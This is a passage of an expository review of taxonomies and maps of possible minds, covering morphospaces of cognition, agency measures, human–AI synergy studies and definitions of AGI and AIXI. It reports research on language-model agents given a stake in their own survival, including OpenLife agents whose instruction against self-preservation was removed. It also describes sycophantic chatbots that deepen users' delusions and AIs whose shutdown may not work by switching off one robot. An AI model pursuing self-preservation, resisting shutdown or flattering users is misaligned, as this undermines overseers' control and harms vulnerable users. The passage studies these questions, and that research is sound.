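In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) wanted to replace improvised taxonomies with a repeatable method. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and judged that 24 relied on intuition alone.

They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. This makes the second and third tests part of the definition. For the first, they ask the researcher to use the taxonomy's purpose to choose a "meta-characteristic", a general property from which all the others should follow. Someone sorting computers by processing power will look at processors and memory, while someone sorting them by how people use them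 will look at the interface.

The researcher can then work from cases to concepts, by collecting objects, noting how they differ and grouping the differences into dimensions. Another option is to propose the dimensions first and then look for objects with each characteristic. The researcher can switch between these methods from one round to the next.

Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate the first route on mobile phone applications, starting with voice calls, messaging and mobile TV. Calls and TV happen in real time, but messaging does not. TV only sends information to the user, while the other two carry it both ways. These differences give two dimensions with two characteristics each, which makes four combinations. The three applications leave one combination empty, one-way information that need not arrive in real time, which a downloaded newspaper would fill.

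A researcher with plenty of data but little understanding of the subject is better off starting from cases, and one with good understanding but little data is better off starting from concepts. Nickerson and colleagues advise a researcher who has neither to study the subject further before attempting a taxonomy. Kelly admits that we are "totally ignorant" of the landscape of possible intelligence, which suggests that lists of future minds are premature. Goertzel's chapter contains a partial answer, which is that we already know something from theory about any mind with limited memory and time. It must have some way to choose what to forget and which options to ignore, or the number of possibilities will overwhelm it.

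The researcher repeats the rounds until certain conditions hold. Eight of these are objective:

- The researcher has examined all the objects or a representative sample.
- The last round did not merge or split any objects.
- The last round did not add any dimensions or characteristics.
- The last round did not merge or split any dimensions or characteristics.
- No dimension repeats another.
- No characteristic repeats another within its dimension.
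- No combination of characteristics repeats another.
- Every characteristic has at least one object.

Researchers can choose which of these to apply, and Nickerson and colleagues use only two in their own example, for simplicity. Five further conditions are matters of judgement: the taxonomy should be concise, tell the objects apart well enough to be interesting, cover the whole subject, allow additions, and explain something about the objects rather than describe them in every detail. To keep a taxonomy concise, they suggest that it might be limited to seven dimensions, plus or minus two, which Sloman's fifteen properties would exceed.

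The requirement that every characteristic have an object is the hardest for a taxonomy of future AI to meet. Nobody has built a mind with infinite resources, so a strict researcher would remove that type. But the requirement applies only to single characteristics, not to combinations. One-way information and delayed delivery each occurred among the three phone applications, but never together. A researcher can likewise describe machines that don't exist yet by recombining features of those that do.

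### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, makes this recombination systematic. The analyst lists the dimensions of a design, combines their values in every possible way, and removes the combinations whose values contradict each other. If the *n* dimensions have *k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>, …, *k*<sub>*n*</sub> values, the analyst starts with *k*<sub>1</sub> × *k*<sub>2</sub> × … × *k*<sub>*n*</sub> combinations.

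One way to classify AI systems uses three dimensions. A system can consist of one instance, several copies of one model, or several different models. Either one member decides for the whole system or no single member does. Members can share internal states directly (Goertzel calls this "telepathy"), send messages in language, or exchange nothing. These options give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations.

| Members | Who decides | Exchange internal states | Exchange messages | Exchange nothing |
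|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | One member | struck out | struck out | possible |
| One instance | No single member | struck out | struck out | struck out |
| Copies of one model | One member | possible | possible | struck out |
| Copies of one model | No single member | possible | possible | possible |
| Different models | One member | possible | possible | struck out |
| Different models | No single member | possible | possible | possible |

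A lone instance has no other instance to exchange anything with and must make its own decisions, which rules out five combinations. One member of a group cannot direct the others without sending them anything, which rules out two more and leaves eleven.

Some of the eleven combinations are familiar, such as a lead agent that directs copies of itself by message. Others are stranger, such as a leaderless group of different models that share their internal states. Sharing is difficult in practice because each model has its own internal format, but a translator could convert between formats, so this combination stays on the list. The count also depends on how we define a system. If a group counts as a system only when its members interact, the two groups that exchange nothing drop out and nine combinations remain.

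When there are too many combinations to check one by one, an analyst can check pairs of values instead and strike out every combination that contains an incompatible pair. Ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, but only 405 pairs of values from different dimensions. Checking pairs can miss contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. In the example, "one member decides" and "exchange nothing" are compatible for a lone instance but not for a group, so a check of pairs alone would leave 13 combinations instead of 11.

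A grid of this kind automatically passes the second and third tests if the values in each dimension exclude one another and cover every case. The analyst still chooses the dimensions, and that choice largely determines the count. Ten of the eleven combinations are groups because two of the three values for membership are groups, so the proportion is not evidence that future AI will be a group.

### One language model on every list

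Some present-day language models serve millions of users at once and can start helper agents. On Goertzel's list, such a model is non-embodied if it only exchanges text, and looks flexibly embodied if it can also operate various robots. However, one of Goertzel's marks of a body part is that its owner keeps it, whereas people use tools only occasionally. By that standard, a robot that the model operates only occasionally is more like a tool. If each helper counts as a mind, the model and its helpers form a mindplex under the 2006 definition. If the helpers only carry out orders, the group isn't a mindplex under the 2003 definition, which requires each member to have independent control of its own.

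Hall's levels fit the model badly because its abilities are uneven. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Only the diahuman level allows for such a mixture, but it is so broad that it would arguably include a machine that outdid every human at everything except one ordinary skill. The model is also parahuman to the extent that its developers built it to work with people. Its millions of simultaneous conversations do not make it epihuman, because Hall's thousand people all work on the same project.

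The closest match among Kelly's 29 entries is a mind that stays in unity with its clones, which might describe the model and its helpers. No entry describes a million copies that serve different people and share no thoughts. Kelly's later list doesn't include a mind that designs part of a greater mind while people design the rest.

A language model fits Turchin's definition in two ways, since training is a search for good parameters and the finished model can search for good answers. Yampolskiy also sorts minds by origin, into copies of existing minds, evolved minds, designed minds, and minds that arise by chance from random particle movements. A language model falls between evolved and designed minds, because people design its structure and an automatic process sets its parameters.

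Much of this confusion comes from treating the model as one thing. In the grid of 18 combinations, a lead agent and its helpers clearly fit under copies of one model that exchange messages, with one member in charge. The service as a whole belongs under a different combination, since its copies of one model exchange nothing and no single member is in charge. The two classifications don't contradict each other because they describe systems of different sizes, and, as with counting AIs, we have to choose the unit first.

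### What the lists are good for

Listing a type does not make it likely. Nickerson and colleagues go further and say that taxonomies have no truth value. A taxonomy supplies concepts that people can use to build theories, which are true or false.

The lists are useful because they widen the range of possibilities people consider. In the synopsis of a 2026 talk, the science writer Philip Ball argues that using the human mind as the standard for all others raises the risk of anthropomorphising, and that we should stop doing it. Goertzel began his list after talking with a friend, Meg Heath, about minds spread over many parts. He kept noticing what seemed to be a confusion between minds in general and human minds, and then realised that he sometimes made the same mistake in his own writing.

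A list can also expose a hidden assumption in a plan. For example, a plan to stop an AI by switching off a robot assumes that the AI has exactly one body. Goertzel's list includes minds with several bodies and minds with none, and switching off one robot may not stop either kind. These possibilities are worth considering even if no such machine exists yet, since it takes little effort to consider a type that never appears.

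Goertzel used his list to design an AI system called Novamente. He classified humans as singly embodied, dependent on language and hard to modify, and saw no need to build the same limits into software. Novamente was to be flexibly embodied and able to exchange thoughts directly and rewrite itself radically. In 2006 it was far from complete, and Goertzel acknowledged that the design might have hidden problems that no existing mathematics could reveal in advance. He planned to find out by experiment, and to build something more humanlike if minds with one body and no direct exchange of thoughts turned out to be better.

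## Maps of cognition drawn from existing systems

Besides listing possible minds, many of which nobody has observed, researchers can compare existing systems along a few dimensions to see which combinations of properties are common and which are missing. The resulting map is called a morphospace. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents three, covering cells, animals, swarms, robots, AI systems, and pairs of people and machines. On each map, the known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them.

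### From shells to minds

The palaeontologist David Raup devised the method in the 1960s to study coiled shells. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* describes how he used an analog computer to generate every shell shape that four geometrical parameters allow, so that he could compare the possible shells with real ones. Three parameters are enough to describe the shells of ammonoids, a large group of extinct sea animals: how fast the spiral widens with each turn, how large its open centre is, and how round the shell is in cross-section. When Raup plotted the fossils, most of the space of possible shapes was empty.

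In *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015) explain the pattern by trade-offs. The best shell for growing quickly cannot also be the best for moving through water or for saving material. The fossils fill a triangle along two of the dimensions, with corners close to the shapes that seem best for each of these tasks. The theory predicts that after a mass extinction the survivors' descendants will spread back over the same triangle. Tendler and colleagues found that they did when they compared three periods separated by extinctions. The triangles for any two periods shared 71% to 84% of their combined area.

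Cognition, unlike the dimensions of a shell, has no agreed unit of measurement. Solé and colleagues define it broadly as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they treat this capacity as a matter of degree. Their definition lets them follow Sloman's recommendation to compare very different systems without first deciding which ones have minds.

### The three spaces

The first map mainly covers living systems without neurons. Its dimensions are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development, meaning how much a system takes shape by growing. It includes bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (lab-grown tissues that reproduce features of organs) and xenobots (tiny robots made of living animal cells). A few systems with neurons, such as a simple worm, mark its edge.

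Some entries combine an organism with a structure that people designed. A slime mould left to itself spreads irregularly, but in a maze it settles on a short path between pieces of food. Solé and colleagues model the mould as a network of tubes, in which a flow *Q* through a tube of length *L* and conductivity *D* carries a penalty of ½(*L*/*D*)*Q*<sup>2</sup>. If two tubes of equal conductivity, one 2 cm long and the other 4 cm, connect the same two pieces of food, the total penalty is lowest when two-thirds of the flow goes through the shorter tube. Tubes with more flow become better conductors, which draws in more flow, so the flow gradually concentrates in the shorter tube. The path results from the mould's growth and the walls of the maze together, without the mould calculating a route.

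The map of neural and artificial systems places them by computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between agents, and agency. Individual ants have simple minds but interact intensely. Honeybee colonies rank higher on agency than ants because individual bees learn and remember more, and humans rank higher still. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a wide gap between them and the more capable animals.

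These maps also include hybrid groups of animals and machines. José Halloy and co-workers placed autonomous robots among living insects and had them reproduce the chemical and movement cues the insects respond to. The mixed groups made collective decisions the same way ordinary groups do, and the robots could change a decision even when outnumbered.

The third map covers pairs of one human and one AI. In the paper's text, its dimensions are the AI's cognitive complexity, the human's control over the interaction, and the depth of exchange between the two. The map's caption replaces the human's control with the human's cognitive complexity, which is a different property. A brilliant person who has become dependent on a chatbot would have high cognitive complexity but little control, and Solé and colleagues stress that people can lose control of such a relationship without lacking intelligence.

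### Agency as a stake in survival

The gap between animals and machines depends on what agency means. Solé and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment in order to sustain itself as an organised whole. They then propose a formula.

Let *V* be the system's viability, which measures how far it is from a point of no return such as running out of energy. *V* depends on the state of the system, *x*, and the state of its environment, *E*. Let π be the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected total viability up to a time *T* is

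*J*(π) = 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t*],

and agency is the sensitivity of this total to the policy:

*A* = |∂*J*/∂π|.

In words, a system has high agency if its own choices make a large difference to its continued existence.

For example, suppose an animal looks for food with probability *p* and otherwise stays put. Over the next ten hours, its energy reserve averages 8 units if it looks for food and 2 if it stays put. Then *J* = 10 × [8*p* + 2(1 − *p*)] = 20 + 60*p*, and *A* is the slope, 60. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives a careful answer with probability *p* and a careless one otherwise. Its servers stay on in either case, so if we set its viability at a constant 8 units, *J* is 80 for every *p* and *A* is zero.

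The value of 60 in this example depends on the unit of energy and on the ten-hour period. Over twenty hours with the same averages, it would be 120. Comparing an animal with a machine would require a common scale of viability and a common period, and the formula specifies neither.

A slope can also be misleading for a system that already chooses well. An animal that never forages will starve and one that forages all day may be eaten, so it might do best with six hours a day. At that peak, a few minutes more or less make almost no difference. If the policy is the number of hours, the slope there is zero, so by this formula a perfectly adapted animal has no agency, even though its choice of hours can determine whether it survives. Comparing the best available policy with the worst would fit the idea behind the formula better.

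### AI agents that pursue long tasks

Solé and colleagues place AI low on this axis because people can copy, pause, reset and restart an artificial system without loss to it, its objectives come from outside, and failure has few irreversible consequences for it.

An AI agent that works on a software project for a day still fits this description, since its user can start another copy if it fails. It has plenty of agency under other definitions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, with limited resources and in an environment that is not fully specified. Present-day agents meet this definition, which does not require them to have anything at stake. The gap on the map therefore does not mean that AI systems are passive or unable to pursue a goal for long.

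Researchers can also make an AI agent's survival depend on its choices. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents run by ordinary language models lost two units of energy when they moved and one when they stayed still, and died at zero. *EcoGym* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, includes a freelance-work scenario in which a run ends if the agent's money or energy runs out. The formula therefore gives agents in these settings some agency, but it gives the same model almost no agency when it runs on a company's servers. The formula partly measures the arrangement around a model, which a developer can change without changing the model.

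The fullest test so far, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), took place outside simulations. It gave six language-model agents memory, internet access and a budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out was counted as dead. One agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves, which gave the agents direct influence over their own survival.

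None of the agents earned enough to keep going on the starting balance of $600, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. After about twelve weeks, one agent had sold a book of its essays for $5, the first income any of them had earned independently. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a language model that is good at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own persistence. They partly blame phone verification and other online checks, which shut out agents that act for themselves.

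The basic income lowered the agents' agency under the formula because it made their survival depend less on what they did. But the share of their messages that were unprompted stayed high. This activity is hard to interpret because the researchers had also deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason for such difficulties. It argues that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing where the system ends, what counts as the cause of its actions, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. The boundary matters for an OpenLife agent, as it does when counting AIs, because the agent with its memories and budget can die while the underlying language model is unaffected.

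*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can be robust, adaptive and self-maintaining while mostly restoring its earlier state, and that such a system falls short of agency in a strong sense. By that standard, giving a system a budget that can run out would not be enough to make it an agent.

### Instrumental, co-operative and integrated hybrids

Solé and colleagues sort human–AI hybrids into three classes. In an *instrumental* hybrid, the human firmly controls a simple machine and exchanges little with it. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, older expert systems, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

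In a *co-operative* hybrid, both partners are capable, but the exchange between them is moderate or low. One example is a person drafting a report with a language model. The partnership lasts only while the two have compatible goals and behaviour, so someone has to keep checking that they do.

In an *integrated* hybrid, a person and a capable AI are so closely coupled that they share perception, control and decisions. Examples include future brain–computer interfaces and people who use a language model constantly. In the healthy form, the person can still monitor and correct the combined system. Solé and colleagues call the unhealthy form the "humanbot". For instance, an isolated person may grow attached to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, so that each conversation strengthens a delusion.

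These classes leave out one combination, a simple machine with a close connection to its user. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a person with paralysis flew a virtual quadcopter using software that decoded finger movements from their brain activity. The connection is very close, but the software only translates movements and has no complex cognition of its own.

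### How well human–AI pairs perform

Researchers say that a human-AI hybrid shows synergy if it does better than either member alone, and augmentation if it does better than the human alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported them as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, the hybrids did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

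The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people saw the predictions of an AI that was right 73% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When looking for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, synergy will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

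Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) analyzed only experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. The 1,955 results, from 420 papers, show much the same pattern. Pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Pairs did relatively well when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this could have other causes, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

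The design of the experiments may explain some of the disappointing results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without such feedback, people have little way to learn when the AI is reliable. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so its benefit is promising but unproven.

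Conversation may matter as well. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, the language model Llama-3.1-8B 39% and GPT-4o 71%. People who could talk to a model gained 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o, and on average people with either model did better than the person or the model alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

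Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with data from people who received advice from an AI but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. The comparison favours conversation, although the two sets of data came from different tasks and different AI systems. Both language models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and a person may have much less to add to a stronger model.

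They also found that skill at working with an AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill with an AI could not be predicted from their skill alone. A map with an axis for human cognitive complexity would miss this collaborative skill, which affects how well a person and an AI perform together.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* also measures a closer coupling, in which people controlled robots in a kitchen with their eyes, muscles and brain signals. They completed 13.3% of the tasks when they had to steer almost everything themselves, 80.0% when they shared control with the robots, and 66.7% when the robots had the most autonomy. The most autonomous setting was the fastest and easiest to use, but its decisions depended on a brain-signal decoder that was right only 59% of the time. The gap between 80.0% and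 66.7% may be due to chance, but the completion rate did not rise consistently with the robots' autonomy.

### What an empty region shows

The systems on the three maps are real, which is an advantage over a list of imagined minds, but their positions are less certain. Solé and colleagues say that they placed the systems relative to one another and that the spaces are not metric, so the distance between two points has no numerical meaning. They also chose the axes. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier map that compared some of the same animals and machines by autonomic, computational and social complexity. When the axes change, two systems that were close together can end up far apart, and a gap may disappear.

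Some gaps will also appear by chance. If we divide each of three axes into four levels and place 30 systems at random in the resulting 64 cells, about 40 cells will be empty on average. An empty region needs an explanation only if it is larger, or more closely surrounded by known systems, than we would expect by chance.

Solé and colleagues write that the gaps in the map of systems without neurons represent forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have produced, rather than impossible ones. In their general discussion, however, they say gaps reflect "deep constraints and trade-offs". Either interpretation can be right for a particular gap, but the map alone is not enough to determine which.

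At least one gap was possible to fill. The part of the human–AI map with high cognitive complexity and rich conversation was almost empty until language models filled it. Other gaps may persist because nobody has looked, and Solé and colleagues acknowledge that present experimental methods favour systems with familiar materials and timescales. Apparent limits can be wrong even for shells. Tendler and colleagues note that some ammonoids and their probable ancestors had shells beyond a curve that researchers had proposed as a limit. The suggested reason for the limit was that, beyond the curve, the turns of the spiral no longer overlap and the shell is weaker.

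A study of songbirds shows how much work it takes to explain a single gap. *Birds That Don't Exist* (Chia, Swain and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,378 species by ten body measurements and found that a large group of songbirds has no medium-sized species with a fairly thin beak, although many of its species surround that gap on the map. The study considered seven explanations. Simulations of random evolution counted against chance, because they rarely produced such a long-lasting gap and never produced one in so crowded a region. Extinction was unlikely because neither reconstructed ancestors nor recently extinct species fell inside the gap, and missing data could not account for it either. Birds from other groups have this shape and live in the same parts of the world, so the shape is viable and there are places for such birds to live. The remaining explanation was that those other birds had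 occupied these places first and kept competitors out.

If independent lineages keep converging on the same few designs, the alternatives may be hard to reach or may not work. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, point out that the camera eye evolved many times in unrelated animals, and that birds and mammals have similar mental abilities despite some 340 million years of separate brain evolution. The argument is weaker for AI, because engineers often borrowed ideas from brains rather than arriving at them independently.

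### How to make the maps testable

The most useful improvement to these maps would be to measure their axes. *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics* describes a map of human brain networks whose axes are quantities computed from the wiring, such as how efficiently signals can travel. The researchers rewired the networks in simulation and found many workable variants near the real ones, even with total wiring cost held constant. This showed that nearby empty regions of the map were geometrically possible, but not that a living brain could develop there.

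When placing systems on the map requires judgement, several people could place them independently. If they disagreed about whether an ant colony has more agency than a team of AI agents, the map would need a clearer definition of agency before anyone interpreted its gaps.

Researchers could test the agency axis directly by fixing the boundary of an AI agent, the period and the measure of viability, then running the agent many times with different policies and recording how long it survived. An experiment like OpenLife could vary how often the agents wake and whether they can earn money, while keeping the underlying model the same. If survival then depended strongly on the agents' choices, they would move into the gap, and it would be clear that the gap came from how people deploy AI rather than from a limit on artificial systems.

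The human–AI map would be testable if it made predictions about performance, for example that deeper exchange helps a pair as long as the human keeps control. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive one-way advice from a language model or to converse with the same model, and separately vary who makes the final decision. They should also test the model alone, since most of the studies in the 2026 analysis did not and so could not detect synergy.

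## Levels of intelligence, from narrow AI to superintelligence

Most discussions of future AI rank systems on a single scale with three levels: narrow AI, which does one kind of task, then AGI, then superintelligence. This scale mixes two properties, because the step from narrow AI to AGI adds breadth, while the step from AGI to superintelligence mainly adds skill. A chess engine that beats every human is at the lowest level because it has far less breadth than an AGI needs, even though it has far more skill.

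Language models have also not gained abilities in the order that a ladder suggests, in which machines gain the abilities of each level before those of the next.

### Hintze's four types

The computer scientist Arend Hintze, in *The four types of AI*, proposed a ladder in 2016 that ranks machines by what they can represent:

1. *Reactive machines* respond only to the present. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, chose its moves from the current position and ignored almost everything before it.
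2. Machines with *limited memory* also use the recent past. A self-driving car tracks the speed of nearby cars, but does not save what it sees as experience to learn from.
3. Machines with a *theory of mind* represent other people as having thoughts and feelings that affect what they do.
4. *Self-aware* machines represent themselves.

Hintze regarded the first two types as existing technology and the other two as future steps. To get past the second type, machines would have to remember their experiences and learn from them how to handle new situations.

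Language models partly reached the third rung without completing this step. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and the model can follow a conversation only because the earlier text is part of its input, which counts as limited memory. But if someone asks a present-day model why the driver behind them is honking, Hintze's example of reasoning about other minds, it will probably suggest that the driver is impatient. Giving that answer may take much less than a human understanding of other people, but Hintze gives no test for the difference.

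Memory can hold back even a very capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories instead of losing them. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

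Ability at the third level is uneven too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

Hintze's fourth type combines self-awareness with consciousness, treating them as the same property. But a system can represent itself without being conscious, and it can do so wrongly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept writing that it was in a simulation when it had reached the real internet. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines self-awareness as an understanding of oneself and leaves consciousness out.

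Rosenbloom's own scale has three nested levels. *Immediate* intelligence chooses the best action here and now, *cumulative* intelligence adds learning throughout life, and *full-spectrum* intelligence adds most of what else humans have, such as language, collaboration and feelings. Language models do not fit this order well either. They are strong in language, which belongs to the full-spectrum level, but they do most of their learning before anyone uses them, which Rosenbloom counts as only an approximation to cumulative intelligence.

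### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates an AI system's skill separately from its breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the framework's three axes as performance, generality and autonomy. The performance levels are *emerging*, *competent* (at least as good as the median skilled adult), *expert* (at least the 90th percentile), *virtuoso* (at least the 99th percentile) and *superhuman* (better than everyone). A system at any level can be narrow or general, so the chess engine is a superhuman narrow AI.

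*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the principles behind the levels. They judge a system by what it can do, whatever process it uses, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor a body. It must be able to learn new skills, and the tasks used to test it should have some real-world value. It need not have been deployed, because legal or ethical objections could prevent deployment without making the system less capable.

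Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or tests. Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, therefore has considerable control over the standard for judging them.

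Another difficulty is combining results from many tasks into one level. Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile of skilled adults in four abilities and the 20th in a fifth, while system B is at the 60th in all five. A has the higher average, 80 against 60. Both systems pass if the competent level requires reaching the median in most abilities, but only B passes if it requires this in every ability.

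*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the strict rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and awards a level only if a system's worst result in each family passes that family's threshold. Levels defined this way don't require intelligence to be a single quantity. But because a level depends only on a system's weakest results, it hides the system's strengths, and A would rank below B.

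Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says the field still lacks the empirical grounding to measure progress well. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, so that a system would have a profile of abilities as well as a level.

### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Morris and colleagues' "competent" level. Models already surpass people at many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects.

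Other definitions set different thresholds:

- Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
- Definitions that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews include the ability to automate nearly all AI research and development, and a measurable effect on the whole economy.

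A system that knows as much as a well-educated adult but needs a thousand examples to learn a new card game could meet the first definition and fail the second. A system could also meet both definitions and have little effect on the economy, for instance if regulators kept it off the market.

The definition of superintelligence depends even more on whom the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues' top level compares a system with individual people, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with a very large organisation of experts. They limit these experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which raises the threshold. Without this limit, people could in the extreme case match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task.

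Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans can no longer improve its performance. They decide against this definition, partly because it is even stricter and partly because it suggests that humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. A system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence. These two levels are one step apart on the ladder, but the gap between one median person and an organisation of experts is very large.

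### A measure without humans

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't refer to people. It gives an agent, π, the score

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ, which includes both a world and a rule for rewarding the agent. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity because there are infinitely many environments, but with a suitable way of coding programs, these weights add up to no more than one.

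Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze, and that their descriptions take 2 and 4 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The game has a weight of 1/4 and the maze 1/16. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, which gives it a score of 0.8/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2125. Agent B is worse at the game and better at the maze. If we swap the lengths of the two descriptions, the ranking reverses:

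| Agent | Reward in game | Reward in maze | Score if game takes 2 bits, maze 4 | Score if game takes 4 bits, maze 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.213 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.231 |

The length of a description depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for mazes would describe the maze very briefly. The choice of language can change *K* by no more than a constant, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed size. But the constant can be large compared with the difference needed to change a ranking. In the example, the two agents tie if the game's description is one bit shorter than the maze's, while a translator may take thousands of bits. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

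Some rankings are the same for any choice of weights. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it scores higher in every language.

### AIXI as the upper limit

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It then discards or downgrades those that predict its observations badly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the remaining hypotheses.

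Suppose AIXI is pulling a lever that pays out once a day. The hypothesis that the lever always pays takes 10 bits to describe, and the hypothesis that it pays for ten days and then stops takes 17. The odds therefore start at 2<sup>7</sup> to 1, or 128 to 1, in favour of the first. Ten days of payments don't change these odds because both hypotheses predicted them, but if the lever doesn't pay on day 11, AIXI rules out the first. AIXI also explores without a separate instruction to do so, because it tries an unfamiliar lever whenever the information is likely to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

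AIXI is incomputable because it would have to know what every possible program will do, including whether it ever produces an answer, and no general method can determine that. Researchers have designed computable approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say these remain impractical and that the computing power needed for brute-force versions grows very quickly. AIXI also considers only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains itself or another AIXI. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem.

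AIXI is the best agent on average, though a specialised algorithm can still beat it at a particular task. The Legg–Hutter measure therefore sets an upper limit on intelligence, but it has no thresholds for AGI or superintelligence, and nobody can compute a real system's exact score. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, and define the points on that continuum by comparison with people.

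### Whether intelligence is one quantity

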